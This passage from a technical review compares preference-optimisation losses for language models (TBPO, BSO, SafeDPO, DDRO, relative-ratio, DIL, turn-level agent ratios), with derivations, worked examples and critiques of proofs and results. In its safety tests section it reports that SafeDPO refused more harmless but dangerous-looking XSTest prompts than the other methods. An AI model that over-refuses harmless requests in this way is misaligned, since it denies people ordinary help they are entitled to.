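TBPO drops the single comparison and assumes one at every position. At step $t$ it compares the preferred response's token $a_t^w$, after its own prefix $s_t^w$, with the rejected response's token $a_t^l$ after $s_t^l$:

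$$P(a_t^w\succ a_t^l)=\sigma(S_t^w-S_t^l).$$

Here $S_t^w$ and $S_t^l$ are the two tokens' scores, which are action values in TBPO-Q and advantages in TBPO-A. Substituting the expressions for $Q$ or $A$ gives a model ratio for each step,

$$R_t=\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l|s_t^l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w|s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l|s_t^l)\,\pi_\theta(a_t^w|s_t^w)}\;w_t\right]^\beta,$$

which is BPO's ratio for single tokens with a correction $w_t$ for the different prefixes. The two versions are

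$$w_t^{Q}=\frac{Z(s_t^l)}{Z(s_t^w)},\qquad w_t^{A}=\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(s_t^l)-\mathrm{KL}(s_t^w)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(s)$ is the divergence of the reference from $\pi^+$ at prefix $s$. Both equal 1 at the first token, where the prefixes are the same. (This $w_t$ is part of the ratio and shouldn't be confused with the pair weight $w(u)$.)

The loss applies the Bregman formula at each step and averages:

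$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h'(R_t)R_t-h(R_t)-h'(1/R_t)\Big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. *TokenRatio* uses the SBA generator with $\lambda=0$ and $s=4$, so each token contributes $(R_t+\log R_t)/4$ plus a constant.

The table works through C ("Yes!") against A ("No.") at $\beta=1$, with the policy set to $\pi^+$.

| | Token 1: "Yes" against "No" | Token 2: "!" against "." |
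|---|---|---|
| Difference in log-ratios | 0.970 | 0.357 |
| $w_t$, TBPO-Q | 1 | 0.357 |
| $w_t$, TBPO-A | 1 | 0.943 |
| $R_t$, TBPO-Q | 0.379 | 0.250 |
| $R_t$, TBPO-A | 0.379 | 0.660 |
| Assumed win probability, TBPO-Q | 0.725 | 0.800 |
| Assumed win probability, TBPO-A | 0.725 | 0.602 |

At the second token, TBPO-Q compares "Yes!" with "No." as finished responses. Most of the gap between them already existed after the first word, and the correction accounts for that part. Without the correction, the policy would have to raise the exclamation mark's probability from 0.4 to an impossible 1.6 to match the ratio. TBPO-A subtracts the prefix's value from both scores, so its correction is much smaller.

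The two variants estimate different corrections, although *TokenRatio* explains their similar scores by saying that the corrections are the same. The logarithms of $w_t^Q$ and $w_t^A$ differ by the difference between the two prefixes' state values, divided by $\beta$, which can be large at $\beta=0.1$.

### Testing the proof

The proof defines the probability that one whole prefix beats another as the product of the token probabilities. For TBPO-A, this product is $0.725\times0.602=0.437$ for C over A and 0.109 for A over C. These sum to only 0.546 because the remaining probability belongs to outcomes in which each response wins one token, which can't occur in a dataset with one label per pair. So for prefixes longer than one token, the products aren't the probabilities of the two possible labels. The last step of the proof also replaces an average over prefixes with an average over labelled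 responses, which is valid only if later comparisons don't change how often a prefix appears as the winner.

With real labels, every token in a response inherits the response's label. If both responses come from the reference policy, "Yes" beats "No" in 72% of the labels, the average of 2/3 for B and 4/5 for C, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. At the second token, "!" after "Yes" beats "." after "No" in 80%.

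TBPO-Q assumed 72.5% and 80%, so its model is nearly right. The fit is exact at the last token, where the action value is the reward, but only approximate at earlier tokens, because an average of win probabilities is not the win probability of an average reward. Given unlimited labels and a freely learned correction for each prefix, TBPO-Q would reach (0.280, 0.309, 0.411) with any generator, which is close to $\pi^+$ and a little further from $\pi^*$. If other models wrote the responses, the label shares would depend on how those models continue a prefix, and so would the solution.

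TBPO-A does worse because it assumed 60% at the second token, where the labels show 80%, and the KL correction can't supply the missing difference in prefix value. Fitting C against A would require a probability of 0.87 for the exclamation mark after "Yes", fitting B against A would require 0.11, and fitting B against C would require 0.57. No policy satisfies all three, so the result is a compromise that depends on the generator and on how often each pair occurs.

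The guarantee therefore holds for hypothetical token labels. With the labels people actually collect, TBPO-Q comes close in this small example, but TBPO-A does not.

### Estimating the correction

Neither correction can be computed exactly. TBPO-Q adds a small network on top of the language model's final hidden layer to predict $\log Z(s)$, with its own optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. Gradients from this network don't flow into the language model. If the predictions are poor, training shifts the policy to compensate for the error.

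TBPO-A requires the divergence from $\pi^+$, but $\pi^+$ is the policy that training is meant to find, so TBPO-A uses the current policy instead. Zhang proves that a similar substitution is harmless for a regression loss with the same token-level target, provided the KL divergence is exact or estimated from independent samples. TBPO-A estimates the divergence from a single token as $(\rho-1)-\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This estimate is unbiased only if the token is sampled from the reference policy.

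Reusing the recorded token would be cheap, but would cause a further problem. The logarithms in the estimate would cancel those in the token's margin, $-\log R_t$, leaving

$$-\log R_t=\beta\,(\rho_t^w-\rho_t^l).$$

The correction would then depend on the tokens being compared, but the derivation requires it to depend only on their prefixes. Zhang warns that a simpler one-token estimate is worse, because it cancels the log-ratio and removes the learning signal.

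### Missing tails and weights that don't fade

Tokens beyond the length of the shorter response get no training signal from that pair. If a 300-token answer is preferred to a 100-token answer because of its conclusion, TBPO trains on only the first 100 tokens of each and leaves the conclusion out, whereas DPO would train on all 300 tokens. TBPO also compares the shorter answer's end-of-response token with whatever token the longer answer has at position 100.

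Unlike DPO, TBPO also keeps training at almost full strength on pairs that the model already separates well. Suppose that, ignoring the correction, the margin is 0.01 at each of 300 tokens. The response margin is then 3, and DPO's weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047. TBPO's weight on each token has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.498, because each token's margin is small. Dividing by $T$ shrinks the whole gradient, but the RMSprop optimiser used in the experiments largely cancels a constant factor.

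The choice of generator also matters less at the token level. All the losses in the family behave alike near a margin of zero, apart from scale, so different generators produce nearly the same update as long as token ratios stay near 1.

### Results

*TokenRatio* tested TBPO in the same experiments where sequence-level BPO scored slightly below DPO. TBPO made one pass over the data with $\beta=0.1$. The scores below are averages over the six benchmarks.

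| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Training time relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.24 | 59.30 | 1.00 |
| TDPO | 67.91 | 58.41 | 1.33 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.82 | 59.66 | 3.04 |
| TBPO, $w_t=1$ | 68.37 | – | – |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 | 60.95 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 | 60.73 | 1.41 |
| TBPO-Q, 10% of labels flipped | 67.47 | – | – |
| TBPO-A, 10% of labels flipped | 67.63 | – | – |

On Llama, the lead over DPO is about 4 points, which is more than six standard errors, counting only the variation due to the choice of test questions. The lead is largest on ARC's science questions (64.1 against 56.1) and on GSM8K (79 against 74). On Mistral, the lead is 1.4 to 1.7 points, or a little over two standard errors, and nearly half of it comes from GSM8K.

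Fixing $w_t$ at 1 keeps about half of the gain on Llama. That half comes from averaging a loss over tokens without correcting for the prefixes, and the changes in weighting and length described above could explain much of it. A useful control would be DPO with a higher learning rate, or with its weight held near one half.

With 10% of the labels flipped, both variants lose almost 3 points but still score higher than DPO trained on clean labels. DPO was not tested with flipped labels, so this doesn't show that TBPO is more robust to noise.

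The other tests also favour TBPO. On 200 Helpful and Harmless prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, TBPO-A beat the dataset's preferred response 96% of the time, TBPO-Q 95.5% and DPO 87.5%. The SFT model already won 86.5% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue, TBPO-Q had a win rate of 73% to 77% against DPO, depending on the judge, and 66% to 68% against TDPO.

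TBPO's responses were shorter than the baselines' on the Helpful and Harmless prompts and on Reddit summaries, a task it hadn't trained on. It still had the highest length-controlled win rates, so verbosity can't explain its lead. *TokenRatio* attributes the shorter responses to better early decisions, but ignoring the tails of longer responses could also contribute.

On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, TBPO had higher entropy than DPO, and its samples overlapped no more than DPO's. It also scored higher on Distinct-1, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-1 is weaker evidence of variety because shorter texts repeat fewer words.

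### How much of DPO's simplicity is left

*TokenRatio* claims "DPO-like simplicity" for TBPO in its abstract, which is partly true. TBPO trains on ordinary preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, and takes about one and a half times as long as DPO. But DPO's loss needs only four summed log-probabilities, while TBPO needs the log-probability of each token, aligned by position, and either a second network with its own optimiser or a KL estimate at every prefix.

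The version with $w_t=1$ needs neither, and one can still store the reference log-probabilities in advance. It is not guaranteed to preserve an optimum, but it is the easiest way to try token-level training, and the ablation on Llama suggests that it may beat DPO. TBPO-Q is the better choice for someone who cares about the target, because its assumptions fit labels on whole responses more closely.

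## Changing the target: safety penalties and unpaired responses

All BPO losses target the policy that best balances reward against divergence from the reference. A developer may want a different target, such as a policy that never gives unsafe answers, or may only have responses marked good or bad one at a time. Ratio matching extends to both cases. The developer writes a ratio that identifies the target policy, forms a second ratio by substituting the trainable policy for the target, and matches the two with a Bregman divergence. Several published methods then change the data or the loss to make training practical, which often changes the optimal policy.

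### A penalty for unsafe responses

Bregman Safety Optimization, the method in *BSO*, uses preference pairs with two extra labels. The label $s_w$ is 1 if the preferred response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and $s_l$ does the same for the rejected response. The preferences themselves concern helpfulness only, so an unsafe response can win. The method subtracts a penalty $c$ from the reward of every unsafe response (*BSO* writes it $C$, which would clash with response C here). The optimal policy becomes

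$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-c\,s(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The normaliser cancels between two responses, as in DPO. The margin at this optimum is therefore the log-odds of the helpfulness preference minus $c\,(s_w-s_l)$. To keep the same data ratio as BPO, one moves the penalty into the model ratio:

$$R_\theta=e^{-u}\,e^{-c\,(s_w-s_l)}.$$

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both exponents and inverts the ratio, so the BPO proof still applies. With unlimited helpfulness labels, the loss for every generator has its minimum at $\pi_{\text{safe}}$.

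Suppose response C in the three-response example is unsafe and the penalty is $\ln16$. At $\beta=1$ the multiplier for C falls from 4 to 0.25, and the optimal policy is (0.435, 0.522, 0.043), so C is unlikely but still possible. An infinite penalty would rule C out and give (0.455, 0.545, 0).

With the logistic generator, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(u+c\,(s_w-s_l)\big)$, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind BPO) had already proposed in *SafeDPO*. *SafeDPO* writes the constant $c$ as $\Delta$ and presents it as a safety margin added to the loss, whereas *BSO* derives it from the penalised reward. The constant also plays a different role in each method, because SafeDPO applies the formula to altered data.

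### Swapping and dropping pairs

SafeDPO changes the dataset before training. If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. *BSO* does the same in practice, on the grounds that a large penalty would reverse such preferences anyway.

The pair weights show why the swap is needed. When the winner is unsafe, the model ratio starts at $e^{-c}$. At $c=30$, the logistic loss gives this pair a weight of about $10^{-13}$, but SBA at $\lambda=0.2$ gives it 101, because SBA also emphasises pairs with very small ratios. Pair weights are always positive, so under SBA this pair would push the unsafe response up about 200 times as strongly as an ordinary pair. With unlimited data, labels in which the safe response won would outweigh this push, but a pair with only one label has no opposing labels.

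*BSO*'s theorem does not cover the altered data. After the swap, the safe response wins every mixed pair (one safe and one unsafe response), so the data ratio is zero and the target margin is infinite for any $c$. In the example, the target moves from (0.435, 0.522, 0.043) to (0.455, 0.545, 0). The constant $c$ no longer determines how much probability the ideal policy gives to unsafe responses, and only affects how strongly training pushes toward that policy.

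For the logistic loss, the SafeDPO paper proves that this correctly solves a different problem, in which the policy must give unsafe responses zero probability. It shows that the altered data represent this constraint correctly and that $\Delta$ doesn't change the optimum. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives safe responses at least a minimum probability $\delta$ on every prompt, which is reasonable if the model can refuse.

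The result does not extend to every generator. When $\lambda\ge0$, the SBA loss on a pair that always has the same winner has no lower bound, just as on a pair with a single label. *BSO*'s preferred setting, $\lambda=0.2$, is in this range, so its practical loss has no minimiser.

Dropping pairs has a drawback too. If a prompt has only two recorded responses and both are unsafe, it disappears from training, even though the model may need to learn to refuse that kind of prompt.

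A finite penalty need not be large to come close to the hard constraint. The SafeDPO paper shows that the optimal policy gives unsafe responses a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$c\ \ge\ (r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If rewards span 5 units, $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a penalty of 6.9 keeps the total below one in a million.

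### Training from a ratio of e³⁰

*BSO* got its best results at $c=30$ and $\lambda=0.2$. After the swap, a mixed pair has $s_w-s_l=-1$, so its ratio starts at $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. Its SBA weight starts at $e^{36}/4$, or about $10^{15}$, while the weight of a pair of two safe responses starts at 0.5. The choice of 30 is surprising because the paper says that a large constant causes numerical instability and recommends a moderate one.

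The listed settings contain no floor or ceiling on the ratio. The cap on the gradient norm, together with the RMSprop optimiser and a short warm-up, keeps the updates small. A weight of $10^{15}$ fits easily into 32-bit arithmetic, and the cap then shrinks the batch gradient to an ordinary size.

But the cap cannot restore the balance within a batch. If a batch of 16 contains one new mixed pair, the other 15 pairs contribute roughly one part in $10^{14}$, which 32-bit addition rounds away. The model learns nothing from them until the mixed pair's margin comes within about 3 of 30. The logistic loss avoids this problem because its weight never exceeds 1.

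The same arithmetic may explain why training failed at larger settings. To apply the cap, the software sums the squares of the gradient's entries, and this sum overflows in 32-bit arithmetic once the norm exceeds about $1.8\times10^{19}$. PyTorch's usual clipping function then multiplies the gradient by zero, so the batch has no effect.

| Setting | Starting weight of a mixed pair | Reported result |
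|---|---|---|
| $c=30$, $\lambda=0.2$ | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | best |
| $c=30$, $\lambda=0.5$ | $8.7\times10^{18}$ | usable, somewhat worse |
| $c=30$, $\lambda=0.6$ | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | both scores collapse |
| $c=40$, $\lambda=0.2$ | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | scores drop |

*BSO* attributes both failures to too much emphasis on safety. But both begin at the same starting weight, just above the point where the squares in the gradient norm would overflow, so overflow may be the cause. The match could also be a coincidence, since the norm depends on $\beta$ and the model's own gradients as well. A log of gradient norms would show whether overflow occurred.

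### Safety tests

Both teams used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which labels helpfulness and safety separately and has about 3,000 test entries. One scoring model rated helpfulness and another rated harm. *BSO* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B and compared its method with supervised fine-tuning, SafeDPO, and two methods with more stages, Safe RLHF and SACPO. *BSO* reports that its method achieved the best combination of helpfulness and safety on both models, with a larger lead on the smaller one. When DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama responses, it also ranked the method first on both measures.

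The lead over SafeDPO is hard to attribute to the generator, because the Qwen setting was the best found in sweeps over eight penalties and six values of $\lambda$. The paper describes the gain in harmlessness over SafeDPO at that setting as slight.

SafeDPO's tests suggest that the altered data account for most of the gain in safety. The share of safe responses was already high with $\Delta=0$ and stayed high up to $\Delta=20$. Neither adding the same margin to ordinary DPO nor dropping all pairs with unsafe winners reached that level. Dropping those pairs removes the bad examples but doesn't teach the model to avoid them. At $\Delta=50$ helpfulness fell, even though the ideal solution is the same for every $\Delta$.

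On a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, SafeDPO gave safe responses about 97% of the time according to the scoring model. The rate ranged from 95.5% to 97.9% for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. However, SafeDPO refused more harmless prompts than the other methods on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. It at least partly refused 12.4% of these, compared with at most 4% for the other methods. On the unsafe prompts, all of its responses were safe, compared with 81.5% to 86% for the other methods trained explicitly for safety.

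Human annotators also disagreed with the automatic scores about helpfulness. Five people rated responses to 100 questions. They gave the supervised model 0.868 for helpfulness and 0.43 for safety, and gave SafeDPO 0.499 for helpfulness and 0.943 for safety. The automatic evaluations had not ranked the supervised model as the most helpful. *BSO* relies on the same scoring models and has no human evaluation, so its claim to improve both helpfulness and safety needs to be checked against human ratings.

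### Responses without pairs

Many datasets contain single responses that a user marked as good or bad. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) develops a method for such data, DDRO, whose target is the distribution $p^+$ of preferred responses. The derivation makes no assumption about how people compare two responses, so the target exists even when preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

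DDRO assumes instead that the labelled responses came from the reference policy, and that annotators prefer the same share $t$ of them on every prompt:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-,$$

where $p^-$ is the distribution of unpreferred responses. Dividing by $p^+$ and rearranging gives

$$g^*=\frac{p^-}{p^+}=\frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p^+}-t\right).$$

The model ratio $g_\theta$ has $\pi_\theta$ in place of $p^+$. Averaging the Bregman divergence over preferred responses leaves one term with the unknown $g^*$, and since $p^+g^*=p^-$, that term becomes an average over unpreferred responses. The loss is

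$$\mathbb{E}_{+}\big[h'(g_\theta)g_\theta-h(g_\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{-}\big[h'(g_\theta)\big].$$

Here the data already contain two sets of samples, whereas BPO had to create its second set by swapping the responses in each pair. With the logistic generator, the loss is $\mathbb{E}_+[\log(1+g_\theta)]+\mathbb{E}_-[\log(1+1/g_\theta)]$.

The three-response example illustrates this target. If we draw pairs from the reference policy and put each winner in the preferred set and each loser in the unpreferred set, then $t=\tfrac12$, $p^+$ is (0.39, 0.33, 0.28) and $p^-$ is (0.61, 0.27, 0.12). Their average is the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), as the assumption requires. A is still the most likely response under $p^+$, even though people prefer both other responses to A.

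In general, $p^+$ multiplies a response's reference probability by the chance that annotators prefer it, divided by $t$. The probability can therefore increase by at most a factor of $1/t$, which is 2 here, and there is no $\beta$ to adjust for a larger increase. Higuchi and Suzuki stress that DDRO is *statistically consistent*, meaning that it converges to $p^+$ as the data grow. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone is also consistent, but DDRO learns from the unpreferred responses too, which may help when data are limited.

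### Gradient spikes and their first remedy

For a single response, let $\rho=\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. At $t=\tfrac12$ the DDRO loss simplifies, up to constants, to $-\log\rho$ for a preferred response and $-\log(2-\rho)$ for an unpreferred one. The first is the usual supervised loss. The second pushes down the log-probability with strength $\rho/(2-\rho)$, which is 1 at the start of training, where $\rho=1$, and 19 at $\rho=1.9$. It becomes infinite at $\rho=2$, and above that the logarithm is undefined.

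A 300-token response reaches $\rho=2$ if the probability of each token rises by only 0.23%, and an update on one response can easily cause that rise in a similar one.

Higuchi and Suzuki tried to stop the spikes by applying the function $\log\sigma$ to the loss on each response. At $t=\tfrac12$ this changes the two losses to $-\log(2+\rho)$ and $-\log(4-\rho)$. The push on an unpreferred response is then at most 1 for any $\rho$ up to 2, but the optimal policy also changes. In the example, it moves from (0.39, 0.33, 0.28) to about (0.195, 0.405, 0.400), with C at its upper limit of twice its reference probability.

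The consistency theorem applies to the original loss, not to this one. It is also stated with the coefficient of the added KL penalty set to zero. In practice the penalty has no effect on training, because the implementation leaves it out of the gradient.

The modified loss was tested on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and on LLaMA 7B. DDRO matched or beat two other methods for unpaired data, KTO and BCO, on four of five benchmarks. KTO, which models human judgements of gains and losses, was slightly ahead on the fifth, AlpacaEval. On a paired dataset split into single responses, DDRO did about as well as DPO did with the pairs.

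### The relative ratio

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the target $p^+$ and the mixture assumption but match $\rho$ itself to

$$r^*=\frac{p^+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{p^+}{t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-}.$$

This *relative density ratio* can never exceed $1/t$. The logistic loss needs an average over the reference policy, which the mixture assumption supplies as $t$ times the average over preferred responses plus $1-t$ times the average over unpreferred ones. With $T=\log\rho$, the losses are

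$$(1+t)\log(1+e^T)-T\ \ \text{(preferred)},\qquad (1-t)\log(1+e^T)\ \ \text{(unpreferred)}.$$

Their derivatives with respect to $T$ are $(1+t)\sigma(T)-1$ and $(1-t)\sigma(T)$, which both stay between −1 and 1 for any policy. The first is zero at $\rho=1/t$, so $\rho$ stops rising there for a preferred response, even if that response never appears in the unpreferred set. A preference pair with one label has no such stopping point under BPO.

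Takahashi and colleagues attribute DDRO's instability to the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which diverges for responses that annotators never prefer. This explanation is incomplete for the logistic loss, because the gradient stays bounded when $g_\theta$ is very large but spikes as $g_\theta$ approaches zero. The relative ratio still removes these spikes.

They also claim a much tighter convergence bound than DDRO's. Both bounds shrink with the square root of the sample sizes, but DDRO's contains $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest probability of any possible preferred response. For a response with a log-probability of −400, this factor is at least $e^{800}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful for real text. The new bound replaces this factor with a constant that depends on $t$.

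However, the proof bounds how fast the loss changes with the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then treats this as a bound on how fast it changes with $\pi_\theta$. Converting between the two reintroduces a factor of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is just as enormous. The bounded error is also the squared difference between two probabilities of whole responses, which is close to zero for almost any policy. The result that identifies the optimal policy doesn't depend on this argument and still holds.

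The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs. UF-G has either a good or a bad response for each prompt. MIX-14K has both, and DPO used the original pairs.

| Data and loss | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G, relative ratio | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
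| MIX-14K, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K, relative ratio | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

The relative ratio clearly helps the Llama models on UF-G but makes little difference on MIX-14K. DPO, which uses paired responses, does much better on the Qwen models but worse on the Llama models, so pairs help in some cases but not all.

Takahashi and colleagues set $t$ to the share of preferred responses in the dataset, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, and found that the exact value mattered little. The mixture assumption is more worrying, because other models wrote the responses in these datasets. The loss then fits the reference policy multiplied by $p^+/(t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-)$, as closely as it can while the probabilities sum to one. The result may well be a sensible policy, but it differs from $p^+$. An implementation should also average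 the preferred and unpreferred losses separately, because a single average over a mixed batch changes their relative weight when the two sets differ in size.

### Imitating the chosen responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, reached a similar loss from another direction. Their Direct Imitation Learning (DIL) treats the chosen responses as demonstrations by an expert and tries to match $\rho$ to $\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the LSIF generator, the loss on a pair is

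$$-\rho_w+\tfrac12\rho_l^2,$$

and with the KLIEP generator it is $-\log\rho_w+\rho_l$. There is no $\beta$, and the two responses contribute separate terms.

The second term should be an average over responses from the reference policy, but DIL uses the rejected responses instead. Xiao and colleagues say one could use both chosen and rejected responses, but they prefer the rejected ones because the aim is to make those less likely. This substitution changes the target. In the example, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$ is (0.39, 0.33, 0.28), but the DIL loss has its minimum at (0.261, 0.319, 0.419) with LSIF and at (0.290, 0.323, 0.387) with KLIEP. The required ratio is now chosen to rejected, and no policy whose probabilities sum to one can match it on all three responses, so the minimum depends on the generator. The relative-ratio loss is the logistic version of DIL with the second term averaged over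 responses from the reference policy.

The shift may help in practice because it moves the policy further towards what people prefer. The LSIF policy happens to be very close to DPO's optimum at $\beta=1$.

Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO as a special case of DIL by pairing each chosen response with an independent draw from the reference policy. In a real preference pair, the other response is the one that lost the comparison, so it is not an independent draw from that policy. The derived loss has the same formula as DPO, but on ordinary preference data its optimum is the reward-tilted policy, not $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$.

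With Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, DIL with LSIF scored higher than DPO on all six benchmarks for both models. Most of the leads were small, but on GSM8K, where DPO had lowered both models' scores, they were about 10 points (32.2 against 21.8 on Mistral and 49.0 against 38.7 on Llama). On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, Pythia-2.8B trained with DIL beat the dataset's preferred response 65.0% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 59.4% when trained with DPO.

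The probability of the chosen responses fell less under DIL than under DPO or SimPO, and the form of the loss may explain why. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal strength. Under the LSIF loss, the downward push falls to a quarter of its initial strength once the rejected response has dropped to half its reference probability, but the upward push on the chosen response doesn't weaken as the rejected response becomes less likely.

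### Turns in an agent's task

An agent that uses tools produces a long sequence of actions with observations in between, and a few of those actions may decide whether it succeeds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, adapt DIL to this setting by giving each turn $i$ its own weight $\omega_i$ in the ratio:

$$\hat r_\theta=\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i|c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i|c_i)}\right)^{\omega_i},$$

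where $a_i$ is the agent's action, including its reasoning, and $c_i$ is everything before it. The weight depends on how confident the reference policy was, as measured by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Turns above a threshold get a low weight $\omega_L$, since the model presumably knows them already, and the rest get a high weight $\omega_U$.

With the KLIEP generator, the loss on a failed sequence $l$ and a successful one $w$ is, up to a constant,

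$$\hat r_\theta(l)-K_w\log\hat r_\theta(w),\qquad K_w=\prod_i\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i|c_i)^{\,1-\omega_i}.$$

If every weight is 1, then $K_w=1$ and the loss is DIL's KLIEP loss. Otherwise, the derivation of $K_w$ uses failed sequences in place of samples from the reference policy, as DIL does, and assumes that the ideal policy gives every successful action a probability of about one. That assumption can't hold when two different actions succeed in the same situation, so there is no general guarantee about the optimum. $K_w$ can also be extreme. For example, a turn with a log-probability of −50 and a weight of 1.5 multiplies it by $e^{25}$.

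Zhao and colleagues tested the method on agent tasks, including household chores, science experiments and questions that require several searches. They describe its results as competitive with established alignment methods, both on the kinds of task used in training and on new ones.

### Data, ratios and targets

In the table, "preserved" refers to the ideal minimiser with unlimited data, and the last column leaves out $\beta$ and the generator's own parameters.

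| Method | Data needed | Ratio matched | Policy preserved | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO, including DPO | preference pairs | $e^{-u}$ to the odds for the loser | reward-tilted reference | none |
| BSO, original pairs | pairs with safety labels | $e^{-u-c(s_w-s_l)}$ to the same odds | optimum of the penalised reward | $c$ |
| SafeDPO | pairs with safety labels, after swaps and drops | same form, with $\Delta$ for $c$ | reward-tilted reference without unsafe responses | $\Delta$ |
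| BSO in practice, $\lambda\ge0$ | same as SafeDPO | same form as BSO | none; the loss has no minimum | $c$ |
| DDRO | good and bad responses, unpaired | $g_\theta$ to $p^-/p^+$ | $p^+$, but not with the $\log\sigma$ fix | $t$ and a KL coefficient; no $\beta$ |
| Relative ratio | good and bad responses, unpaired | $\rho$ to $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $p^+$, if the mixture assumption holds | $t$; no $\beta$ |
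| DIL | pairs | $\rho$ to chosen over rejected | depends on the generator | none; no $\beta$ |
| Turn-level ratio | successful and failed agent runs | weighted product of turn ratios | no general guarantee | $\omega_L$, $\omega_U$ and a threshold; no $\beta$ |
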